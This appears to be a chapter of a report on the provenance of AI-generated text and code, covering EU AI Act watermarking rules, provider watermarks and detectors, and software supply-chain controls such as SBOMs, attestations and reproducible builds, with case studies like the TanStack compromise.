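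### Privacy, deletion and missing logs

A searchable log can expose what other people have asked a chatbot to write. Even if the service answers only "match" or "no match", someone could submit a guess at a confidential letter and learn whether a similar one exists. Krishna and colleagues propose restricting access to trusted users, such as teachers, and limiting the number of searches. Sadasivan and colleagues consider storing conversations a serious privacy risk in itself.

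Deleting records sooner protects users but leaves less to search. In 2023, OpenAI kept conversations for 30 days after a user chose not to have them saved. If a provider deletes a record after 30 days, a teacher won't find it when a student waits six weeks to submit the essay. Keeping records longer increases the privacy risk and the number of false matches. Krishna and colleagues argue that the need to detect AI text could justify refusing some deletion requests under European data-protection law, but this is their own reading of the law.

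People who run an open model on their own computers create no provider log, and they can generate text without a watermark. According to IPTC, signed metadata and watermarks are expected under the European code of practice, while logging is optional.

### Detecting AI output and proving origin

A record, such as signed metadata or a provider's log, can help show that AI made something or that something is exactly what its maker signed. Whether people want to preserve the record depends on which of these it would show. A press office has reason to keep the credential attached if it wants readers to trust its statement, while a student hiding a chatbot's role benefits from breaking the link between the essay and the log.

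Rewriting therefore does much less damage to proof of origin. If someone changes "postponed" to "cancelled" in the committee's statement, they cannot sign the result as the press office. A faithful paraphrase also lacks a valid signature from the office, and rightly, because the office did not approve that wording. The reader can look for the signed original, but the missing signature does not show that the paraphrase is false or that AI wrote it.

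A signature also doesn't establish who wrote the text, because a student can sign a chatbot's essay as easily as their own. Proving authorship requires a trustworthy record of the writing process, such as Blanchard's transcripts of the chardet rewrite. A later section covers build attestations and component lists, which are related records in software development.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), the association of European public broadcasters, recommends using detection and proof of origin together. Proof of origin cannot identify who made an unsigned rumour, and a detector's result on a genuine broadcast is a poor substitute for the broadcaster's own signature.

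### What proof of origin demands of publishers

A missing credential is informative only if genuine publishers sign nearly everything they publish. Suppose that 1,000 statements circulate under the committee's name, 900 genuine and 100 fake. The forgers cannot produce the committee's valid signature.

| Genuine statements that reach readers with a valid credential | Unsigned genuine statements | Unsigned fakes | Share of unsigned statements that are fake |
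|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 720 | 100 | 12% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

If the office signed all 900 of its statements but websites removed the credentials from half of them, the unsigned statements would be 450 genuine ones and 100 fakes. Only 18% would be fake, so a reader who rejected every unsigned statement would mostly reject genuine ones. The system also depends on websites preserving credentials and readers checking them.

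Publishers would have to protect their private keys, replace stolen ones and keep old files verifiable. Cameras need secure hardware as well. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional camera that works offline cannot provide high-confidence credentials, because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing process.

The burden is heaviest for people who have little support or good reasons to stay anonymous. C2PA's standard is royalty-free and does not require a signer to reveal a creator's identity, but a signature from an unknown source gives readers little reason to trust the content. A witness who films police violence on an old phone may have genuine footage but no credential. C2PA says it does not want unsigned media to be universally less trusted, but it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust such media.

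## What European rules require marks to survive

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI in the EU to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, and to provide a way to detect that the output is AI-generated or manipulated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to those already on the market.

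The marks and detectors must meet four requirements, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define roughly as follows:

- Effective: the provider can detect its marks, and people can tell its system's output from other content.
- Reliable: detection is accurate for unaltered content of every kind the system produces.
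- Robust: detection stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: detection works across different providers' systems.

All four requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. According to the Guidelines, feasibility does not depend on a particular company's resources, and the "state of the art" means accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. The semantic watermarks that did best against paraphrase are still experimental, so on this reading the law probably does not yet require them. Providers must keep up as the state of the art advances. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

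### What the Code of Practice requires for text

Most of the technical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but signatories may be able to show compliance more simply, according to the Commission's web page on the Code. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190. Information Age lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to the rules.

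Text in a PDF or Word file needs both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, because the Code treats it as unable to carry metadata. But C2PA can embed metadata in plain text as invisible characters, though these would not survive a paraphrase either. The Code applies its robustness requirement to all of a provider's marks together, so in plain text the watermark alone has to meet it.

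Very short text is exempt, but plain text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) must carry a watermark. The Code allows for less reliable detection at this length than in very long texts.

The marks must also withstand what the Code calls typical processing. For text, this includes replacing words, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and "translation cycles". A watermark in word choice survives printing and scanning if the software reads the words correctly, but paraphrase and translation are much harder to survive. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, a paraphrase halved the detection rate for SynthID-Text in research summaries, and translation into French and back lowered it further.

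The Code's robustness rules set no minimum detection rate after such changes. Signatories must keep detection at its "intended performance levels" as far as technically feasible, and they can use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A company whose watermark usually disappears after a paraphrase could therefore argue that it complies because no established method does better. National authorities can review the company's tests and may disagree.

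When the public may see AI content, the Code normally requires a public detector. But for watermarks in plain text, companies may restrict the detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, because its results may be misleading. This restriction is supposed to end once more reliable methods become standard. Until then, most readers cannot check a text themselves, even though the duty is meant to help people recognise AI output. Goedecke, an engineer who wrote an explainer on these watermarks, expects the Act eventually to require free detection for every EU citizen. Wider access would also let people trying to remove a watermark test whether they had succeeded.

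Under the Code, logging is optional, and a log alone is not enough. A log kept for this purpose may contain only the system's output, and users must have control over what it stores and for how long. Both conditions make a log less useful as evidence. Prompts could clear a wrongly accused student, but the log may not store them. A student who did get an essay from a chatbot could presumably choose not to have it logged.

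Detection without marks, including by the style detectors described earlier, is also optional. According to the Code, these methods were not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements when the Commission published it.

### Which rewrites need a mark

The duty to mark AI output does not cover standard editing, or changes that leave the input and its meaning substantially intact. The Commission's Guidelines give grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and AI translation as examples of exempt changes. The duty does cover summaries and "paraphrasing or rewriting text that changes style, structure and meaning".

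It is unclear whether these rules exempt a faithful paraphrase. Read literally, the example covers only a paraphrase that changes style, structure and meaning together. But the general test in the same Guidelines treats a change as substantial if it affects meaning, style or intent. The paraphrase of the committee's sentence changes the order and is slightly more informal but keeps the meaning, so it seems exempt under the example but may not be under the general test. The Guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, which a chatbot operator can hardly make for every reply.

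Article 50(2) does not require AI systems, including coding assistants, to mark source code or comments that form an integral part of it, because the code is written for a computer to run.

The Code requires marks to withstand "translation cycles", which most naturally means translation into another language and back. If Claude writes an article, its mark should therefore survive a later translation as far as that is feasible. The Guidelines exempt translations from marking, so using AI to translate an article written by a person does not create a duty to mark it. These rules are compatible because they concern different steps, and together they tie the mark to the origin of the content, regardless of which tool produced the final wording.

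A token-level watermark behaves in the opposite way because it depends on which system chose the words. The table compares two ways the committee's press office could produce a long statement in German.

| English original | Translator | Duty to mark the translation | Claude's watermark in the German text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the press office | Claude | None | Present |
| Written by Claude | A program without a watermark | None for the translator, but Claude's original mark should survive if feasible | Probably undetectable |

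The last entry is based on tests by Schäfer and colleagues, in which SynthID-Text rarely survived translation into German. A semantic watermark would come closer to what the rules describe if it worked across languages, but Schäfer and colleagues' own scheme did not do so reliably. Under the Code, signatories are to try to preserve existing metadata when their systems transform a file, but this does not apply to watermarks.

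### Claude's watermark in practice

Anthropic lists 19 Claude models that now watermark text, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models have had the watermark since launch, and Anthropic added it to older ones during the transition period. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model samples tokens.

The watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, is sparser in code but can still affect arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. The law does not require a mark in either the code or its comments.

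Anthropic acknowledges that paraphrase and translation can remove its watermark. The Code treats both as typical processing, so current practice falls well short of the robustness the Code describes. Anthropic is not necessarily breaking the rules, since they require only what is feasible. Anthropic's public explanations of the watermark give no detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often it survives.

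Detection is in private preview. Organisations that qualify as experts under the Code can apply for access, and so can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act.

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, which puzzled the AI researcher Raschka, because a company could switch on this kind of watermark for European users alone. One possible reason is that the Act also covers foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU, although the Guidelines exempt incidental or unforeseeable use. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

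### OpenAI, Google and other providers

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that OpenAI's watermark applies by default only to eligible users in the EU. The system, textGrain, hides a statistical signal in word choice. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere in the world, and approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. It has not said whether it will make the watermark a global default.

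OpenAI reported that its text watermark detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less choice of words. The Code starts to require a watermark at 200 tokens, and at that length the detector missed about one in five unedited passages on a fairly favourable subject.

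The 17% in Rijo's title is the share of edited passages that were still detected, not the share of the signal that was left. If the passages were 200 tokens long and their scores followed a bell curve, detection would fall from 80% to 17% when the average score lost a little over half of its excess over unmarked text. With the same share of words changed, the detector might still catch more than half of passages four times as long. But an editor who changes a quarter of the words in a short email could easily remove the mark without meaning to.

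By November 2025, Google was already watermarking text with SynthID and restricting the detector to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). The institute found no text watermark at Anthropic and reported that OpenAI had developed one but not released it. What Meta and Microsoft use for text is less clear.

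As more models add watermarks, paraphrasing a text with another model may replace its watermark rather than remove it. If someone in the EU asks ChatGPT to paraphrase an article by Claude, Claude's watermark may disappear, but the new version should carry OpenAI's. The text would still be detectable as AI output, as Article 50(2) requires, though the detector would attribute the original to the wrong company. To produce a paraphrase with no watermark, the person would need a model that doesn't add one.

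A person checking such a text would have to try each provider's detector in turn. The Code therefore gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They could agree on a standard way to query one another's detectors, or run a shared detector. They could also put a publicly readable signpost in the content to show which detector to use, though a signpost in plain text would have to survive rewriting too.

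### Criticism and defence of the duty

*Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) mainly criticizes Claude for marking text it has only proofread, which the law exempts. Light proofreading would probably not leave a detectable watermark, as Anthropic explained a day after Stan wrote, but the criticism is right about translation.

Stan also finds it odd that an article written entirely by AI can appear without a label if an editor takes responsibility for it. That exception, in Article 50(4), applies only to the labels that publishers show to readers. The AI provider must still add a hidden watermark, so the two rules conflict less than Stan suggests.

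Other critics object that any influence on a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the reply from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code. She says that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the 200-token threshold after discussing it with major providers. Bontcheva is defending her own work, but the evidence for SynthID-Text supports her. Besides the analysis of user feedback described earlier, Google ran a controlled study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. That result does not extend to every watermark, since a green list made one model's code much less likely to work, though source code is exempt.

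The duty may also achieve too little. A study that the European Commission (2026) published in May describes existing techniques as promising. Raschka points out that a model without a watermark can remove the mark by rephrasing the text, though this may make the writing worse because the rewriting model has no information about which words carry the signal. The published tests suggest that one paraphrase by a capable model is often enough to remove the mark. The duty will therefore mainly help identify text that people copy with few changes, and will do little to stop someone who is trying to hide where a text came from.

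A harder problem is that watermarks can lead to false accusations against people who write in a second language. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI held back its text watermark partly because it was concerned about stigmatising non-native English speakers. If a researcher writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation is now watermarked, although the law does not require this. Universities can apply for access to the detector. If one treated a positive result as proof that AI wrote the paper, it would wrongly accuse the researcher, even though the detector had correctly found the watermark.

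## Software supply chains as a test case

European marking duties do not cover source code, so anyone tracing a program's origin has to rely on the controls that software developers already use. Some of these controls do not depend on the code's wording or structure, which makes them a good test of whether any provenance signal survives when a program changes form.

A software supply chain is everything that goes into a program before it reaches its users, including components written by other people, the tools that build the program and the services that distribute it. Many of the components are packages, which developers download from a registry such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript or crates.io for Rust. Packages often depend on other packages, so a company can ship code written by hundreds of people it has never heard of.

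A user needs to know who made each software component, what licence it is under, whether it has known flaws, and whether it is malicious. Knowing one of these is not enough to infer the others. For example, a respected author can publish a serious flaw by mistake, and a malicious package can have an ordinary licence.

### What each control checks

A package signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account approved a file. Most signing schemes establish who built a package, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Of the five package systems it compares, only NuGet and Hex can also show which registry distributed the package. Cargo, the package tool for Rust, has no built-in signing.

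A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, usually with the version, supplier and licence of each. Software can generate most of an SBOM from the program's declared packages. Companies use code-matching tools to find undeclared components. These tools compare files or fragments with a database of open-source code.

Some vulnerability scanners look up each package's name and version in a database of published security advisories, where most flaws have an identifier called a CVE number. Others, called static analysers, search the code for unsafe patterns.

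A build attestation is a signed statement of how a package was built and from what source. Three open projects supply most of the infrastructure for attestations. in-toto defines a format for the statements, Sigstore provides a way to sign them, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets security levels for the service that builds the package.

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions gets an identical file. An outsider can then rebuild a published package from its source and compare the result with the published version, which would reveal code that someone secretly added during the build.

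Some developers label commits (the individual changes in a project's history) that AI helped write. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, adds a line that names Claude as a co-author, but users can turn this off.

### A flawed library in a new language

Suppose that a small Python library saves files that people upload to a website. Its main function looks like this:

```python
def save_upload(folder, name, data):
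    (folder / name).write_bytes(data)
```

The function doesn't check that the file ends up inside the folder, so an upload with a suitable name could overwrite a file outside it. The author fixed this in version 2.1, and a public advisory warns against all earlier versions.

Another developer wants the library in Rust and asks a language model to port version 2.0, unaware of the advisory. The result includes this function:

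```rust
fn save_upload(folder: &Path, name: &str, data: &[u8]) -> io::Result<()> {
    fs::write(folder.join(name), data)
}
```

The flaw is still there. The developer publishes the port on crates.io under a new name, keeps the original's MIT licence and copyright notice, and states in the documentation that it is a port. The table assumes that both projects use every control available to them.

| Control | Python original, version 2.0 | Rust port |
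|---|---|---|
| Signature or registry account | Original author | Developer of the port |
| SBOM | Original's name, version and licence | Port's name, version and licence |
| Code matching | Match with the original | Probably no match |
| Advisory lookup | Known flaw | No known flaws |
| Static analyser | May warn about the file path | May warn about the file path |
| Build attestation | Valid, names the original's source | Valid, names the port's source |
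| Reproducible build | Package matches its source | Package matches its source |
| Commit labels | None | AI help |

The signature or account correctly identifies the person who published the port and is now responsible for it. The original author appears only in the copyright notice and the documentation, which most automatic tools do not use to identify a component.

The SBOM is also accurate, but it does not show that the port came from the Python library, because SBOM generators list a program's dependencies and the port does not depend on that library. The licence listed is correct only because the developer copied it faithfully. If the developer had declared a different licence, the SBOM would have contained the same error, and a dispute like the one over chardet could have followed.

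Code matching probably fails because the two versions share little text beyond a few names. A tool that compared documentation or unusual constants might still detect a resemblance.

The most serious change is in the advisory lookup. The advisory names a Python package, so a scanner that searches for the Rust package finds nothing. A company that replaced the original with the port would see the warning disappear and could reasonably conclude that the flaw was gone too. Even without a port, news of a flaw can take a long time to spread. Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025), in *Tracing Vulnerability Propagation Across Open Source Software Ecosystems*, followed more than 84,000 vulnerabilities across 28 ecosystems and found long delays.

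A static analyser does not need the library's history, so it may find the flaw in either version if it has a suitable rule for the language.

The attestation and the reproducible build confirm that the published package came from the port's own source code, but the flaw is in that source code. The commit label shows that a model helped, but not what the model was translating.

All the information about the port is true, but a user who relied on these tools would probably still miss a flaw that is already public.

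### Searching for copies of a known flaw

Some tools look specifically for copies of flawed code. Bui, Tun and colleagues (2025) tested several of them in *VulCoCo* on rewrites within the same programming language. They took 100 functions with known flaws and made five copies of each. The mildest changes affected only spacing and comments, while the most thorough replaced the function with different code that behaved the same way. They also made copies of the repaired functions, which the tools were supposed to ignore.

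Each tool returned a ranked list of suspected copies. Every flaw had exactly five copies, so the share of the top five results that were correct is also the share of all copies found in the top five.

| Tool | First result correct | Copies found in the first five results |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hash of the code, ignoring names | 98% | 23% |
| FIRE | 94% | 25% |
| MOVERY | 92% | 32% |
| VulCoCo | 95% | 68% |

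The older tools were very good at finding one close copy but missed most of the others. VulCoCo uses embeddings to find similar functions and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to check whether each one still has the flaw. The test may overstate VulCoCo's performance, because Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote most of the altered copies. VulCoCo also wrongly flagged 15 copies of repaired functions, where the repair had typically changed only one or two lines.

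The results on real software are more convincing. VulCoCo found a copy of a flawed function in radare2, a program-analysis tool, even though someone had renamed the function and changed its formatting. The original flaw had a CVE number from 2015. Bui and colleagues sent 400 proposed fixes to 284 projects, which had accepted 75 by June 2025. The other 325 were not necessarily wrong, since maintainers may not have dealt with them. Fifteen of the discoveries received new CVE numbers.

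Porting code to another language removes much of the resemblance that these tools rely on, and it can also change the code's flaws. In *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025), 76.2% of the original programs were vulnerable, compared with 65.0% of the versions translated by language models. Translation out of C removed some flaws because languages such as Rust and Python prevent many memory errors. Mistakes with file paths, like the one in the upload library, became only modestly less common.

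Translation can also introduce new flaws. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Code Crosses Borders*, had five models translate security-related code from Java, PHP, C and C++ into Python, Go and Rust. Depending on the model, between 28.6% and 45% of the translations contained a flaw that the original did not. The rate was lowest, at 18.2%, for translations from C and C++ into Rust. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

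The team also ran static analysers on 60 of the Python translations, which people had already checked by hand. The table shows how many of the real flaws each tool found and how many of its warnings were correct.

| Tool | Flaws found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 29% | 78% |
| Semgrep | 50% | 52% |
| Bandit | 67% | 50% |
| Language model as judge | 76% | 83% |

The test used only 60 programs, so small differences between the tools mean little. But a developer who relied on CodeQL alone would have missed most of the flaws, and half of Bandit's warnings were false alarms. Trained detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar languages. In *Verify Before You Fix* (2026), one detector's F1 score was at least 0.88 on its training language and between 0.74 and 0.78 on others.

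### Tracing a whole program to its source

If a coding agent has rewritten an entire software project, a user who can identify the original can look up its security advisories and licence. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similarity detectors can identify the original. It started from 282 real projects and kept only rewrites that still passed tests of the original's behaviour. Some of the rewrites were in a different programming language from the original.

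The UniXcoder model was the best detector that could handle every case, with an AUC of 0.66 for distinguishing related pairs of projects from unrelated ones. Given 20 candidate sources, it ranked the right one first 22% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Ranking first is weak evidence, because some candidate always comes first, even if the real source is not on the list. Hu and colleagues therefore also required the rewrite to resemble its source more closely than any of a set of independent projects of the same kind did. Under this condition, UniXcoder identified the source in only 1% of cases, and no detector exceeded 2%. Even for Java programs rewritten in Java, where UniXcoder's AUC was 0.83, only 9% of related pairs met the condition.

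This difficulty is a practical case of the converse problem described earlier. About half of the word overlap between a rewrite and its source typically came from vocabulary that the program's task required, and an independent author would use many of the same words.

These rewrites were harder to trace than an ordinary port because the agents had reorganised the code and could not see the original while writing. UniXcoder also dates from 2022, and a current language model that read both programs might do better. A developer who ports a library in good faith usually keeps its structure and states where it came from, but the tools do not use that statement.

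### Half a million lines in 11 days

Until recently, few people could afford to port a large program. In July 2026, Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had moved Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and 11 days after work began, the Rust version passed Bun's entire test suite and replaced the Zig version in the project's main branch. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

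Sumner's account is not neutral, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and he used a version of Claude that was not yet public. But others can inspect the result, and Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June.

Sumner chose a literal port so that his team would recognise the code, but a literal port also keeps old mistakes. The team found 19 regressions in the new version, one of which involved an error that Claude had carried over from the Zig code. A limit in the Rust version was too low, so real projects could now trigger the old error. When they did, the program stopped, whereas in the Zig builds for macOS and Linux the same error could have written data to the wrong part of memory.

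Bun started in 2021 as a line-by-line port of part of esbuild, which is written in Go, so some of its code has gone from Go to Zig to Rust. An advisory about that part of esbuild would not automatically mention Bun. The move from Zig to Rust was less of a problem for scanners because Bun kept its name and continued its version numbers. In the upload library example, the new name hindered scanners as much as the new language did.

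The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto concluded that Bun could move to almost any language in a week or two (quoted in Willison, 2026). Few projects have Bun's test suite or budget, but small libraries need much less of both. An attempt in the refactoring experiments by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, cost less than $20 on average. At that price, a developer who prefers another language can port a small library in an afternoon, and registries will probably receive many such ports.

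### What an attestation records

Attestation is the strongest candidate for a provenance signal that rewriting cannot weaken, because it does not depend on style or similarity. A typical one works as follows:

1. A build service, such as GitHub's, fetches a particular commit from the project's repository and follows the project's release instructions, called a workflow.
2. Software computes a hash of the finished package and puts it in a statement that also identifies the repository and the workflow.
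3. Sigstore issues a certificate that names the workflow and soon expires. The build service signs the statement with the matching key, and a public log records the signature.
4. Anyone who installs the package can recompute the hash, check the signature, and compare the repository and workflow with the ones they expected.

The project does not have to guard a permanent key that someone could steal. On PyPI, an attestation can link a file to the exact commit it came from, and the registry rejects any attestation it cannot verify. PyPI (2024) introduced that rule after finding that nobody could verify many of the site's older signatures.

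As with signed metadata for documents, a rewrite of the code can lose its attestation but cannot produce a new one in the project's name, because that requires access to the project's build.

The record begins with a commit, so it leaves out how the code was written. A developer can invent an algorithm, copy it from a competitor or have a model translate it, and the attestation will look the same. SLSA's newer rules for source code add evidence about who made a commit and whether anyone reviewed it, but not about where the ideas came from.

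Even the link to the source is occasionally inexact. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found releases whose record named the commit that started the release process, although the process then changed the code and built the package from a later commit.

### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. The campaign spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other organisations. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the TanStack wave produced the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. In 2024, two malicious versions of the PyPI package ultralytics had similarly come through the project's own workflow.

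The attackers ran their code inside TanStack's real release process, so the attestations on the malicious packages were genuine. As SLSA (2026) explains in its review of the incident, the attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build service. A user who required all three would still have accepted the packages.

The signatures showed that the packages came from TanStack's release process and that nobody had altered them since. They could not show that the process had run only the code TanStack's developers intended. They would have exposed a similar package built elsewhere, but the attackers used TanStack's own release process.

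The SLSA project says that npm's attestations reach only its Level 2, although several news reports said the packages met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs its own records. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from interfering with one another or accessing its signing credentials, and the project says these requirements would have stopped the attack.

SLSA is defending its own standard, but it names specific requirements that the build did not meet. It also concedes that a perfectly isolated service will still faithfully build malicious source code. And it concedes that developers on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by handing the build to a shared workflow, so their users have to trust whoever controls that workflow instead.

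Both build runs that published the malicious packages failed, a warning sign that the usual attestation checks do not examine. An alert for packages published during failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. Grafana Labs, a downstream victim, reports that outside investigators later found no evidence of tampering with the code it delivers to users.

### When a missing attestation is a warning

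Six weeks before the TanStack attack, someone took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used package, and published two malicious versions. These had no attestation, whereas earlier axios releases had come through the project's registered workflow. pnpm, a tool for installing npm packages, has an optional rule that blocks any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that this rule would have blocked both malicious versions.

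The same rule blocks some legitimate releases. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the rule on, 16 installations failed, and a single release caused 14 of the failures. It was a security fix for an old version of semver, which a maintainer had published by hand. The fix looked the same as an attack when judged only by the attestations.

The rule can help only if a package had better evidence before the attack. Santos-Grueiro examined 1,654 npm packages that attackers had taken over between 2023 and 2026, and only 17.5% had such evidence. The rule would have caught at most 12% of the 4,229 malicious versions. Another 119 versions, about 3%, came through the project's own registered workflow, as TanStack's did, and the rule would have passed them all.

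### How many packages have one

Published figures for the use of attestations range from about 2% to more than 50%, mostly because they count different things.

| What the study counted | Share with an attestation |
|---|---|
| Packages on four registries, by latest release | 2.0% to 6.6% |
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Random npm packages that release regularly | 25.9% |
| Popular npm packages that release regularly | 51.4% |

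The range in the top row comes from Solarin and colleagues, who studied crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems and included abandoned packages. The PyPI figure, from PyPI (2025), is higher because active projects upload more files. The npm figures come from Santos-Grueiro and cover only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years.

Much of the growth comes from defaults. According to Sigstore, Python projects that publish through PyPI's recommended GitHub workflow produce attestations automatically. Users of popular, active packages will therefore see attestations often, but a missing one on an obscure package is no reason for suspicion, because nearly all obscure packages lack them.

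### Rebuilding a package to check it

An independent rebuild can reveal some attacks that a valid attestation cannot. If someone had built TanStack's packages from the same source on separate machines, the result would not have contained the attackers' code and so would not have matched the published packages.

Solarin and colleagues tested how often this check works for ordinary packages. Their software had to find the right source and build instructions from public information, rebuild the package and compare it with the published one. It ignored differences that cannot affect how the program runs, such as timestamps. The table covers packages without attestations, and its last column is the product of the previous two.

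| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matches among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

These figures leave out packages that do not link to a public repository, so the true rates are lower. Crates.io did best partly because its packages usually contain a record of the commit they came from. On npm, packages with attestations did much better, with 53% of all attempts ending in a match. Most of that advantage came from the better habits of projects that use attestations. The recorded information itself raised the match rate by at most 3.6 percentage points on any registry.

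A match is strong evidence that nobody tampered with the build, but a mismatch is much harder to interpret. More than a quarter of the completed rebuilds of attested npm packages failed to match, and common causes included a newer version of a build tool and a file generated during the project's release process. If TanStack's packages had failed such a check, a user might well have blamed one of these causes.

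### Recording the original

A rebuild of the Rust upload library would match the published package, since that package was built from the library's source code. To find the flaw, a tool needs information about the Python original. CycloneDX, a common SBOM format, has a field for a component's ancestors, where the developer of a port can enter the original library and its version. A scanner could then look up advisories for the original as well.

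Such a warning would sometimes be wrong, because a port can remove a flaw, as porting to Rust often does with memory errors. Someone would have to check each case, but they would at least know what to look for. The arrangement also depends on developers filling in the field honestly. Developers who port code in good faith are already willing to name the original, and would only need to put the name where a scanner will read it.
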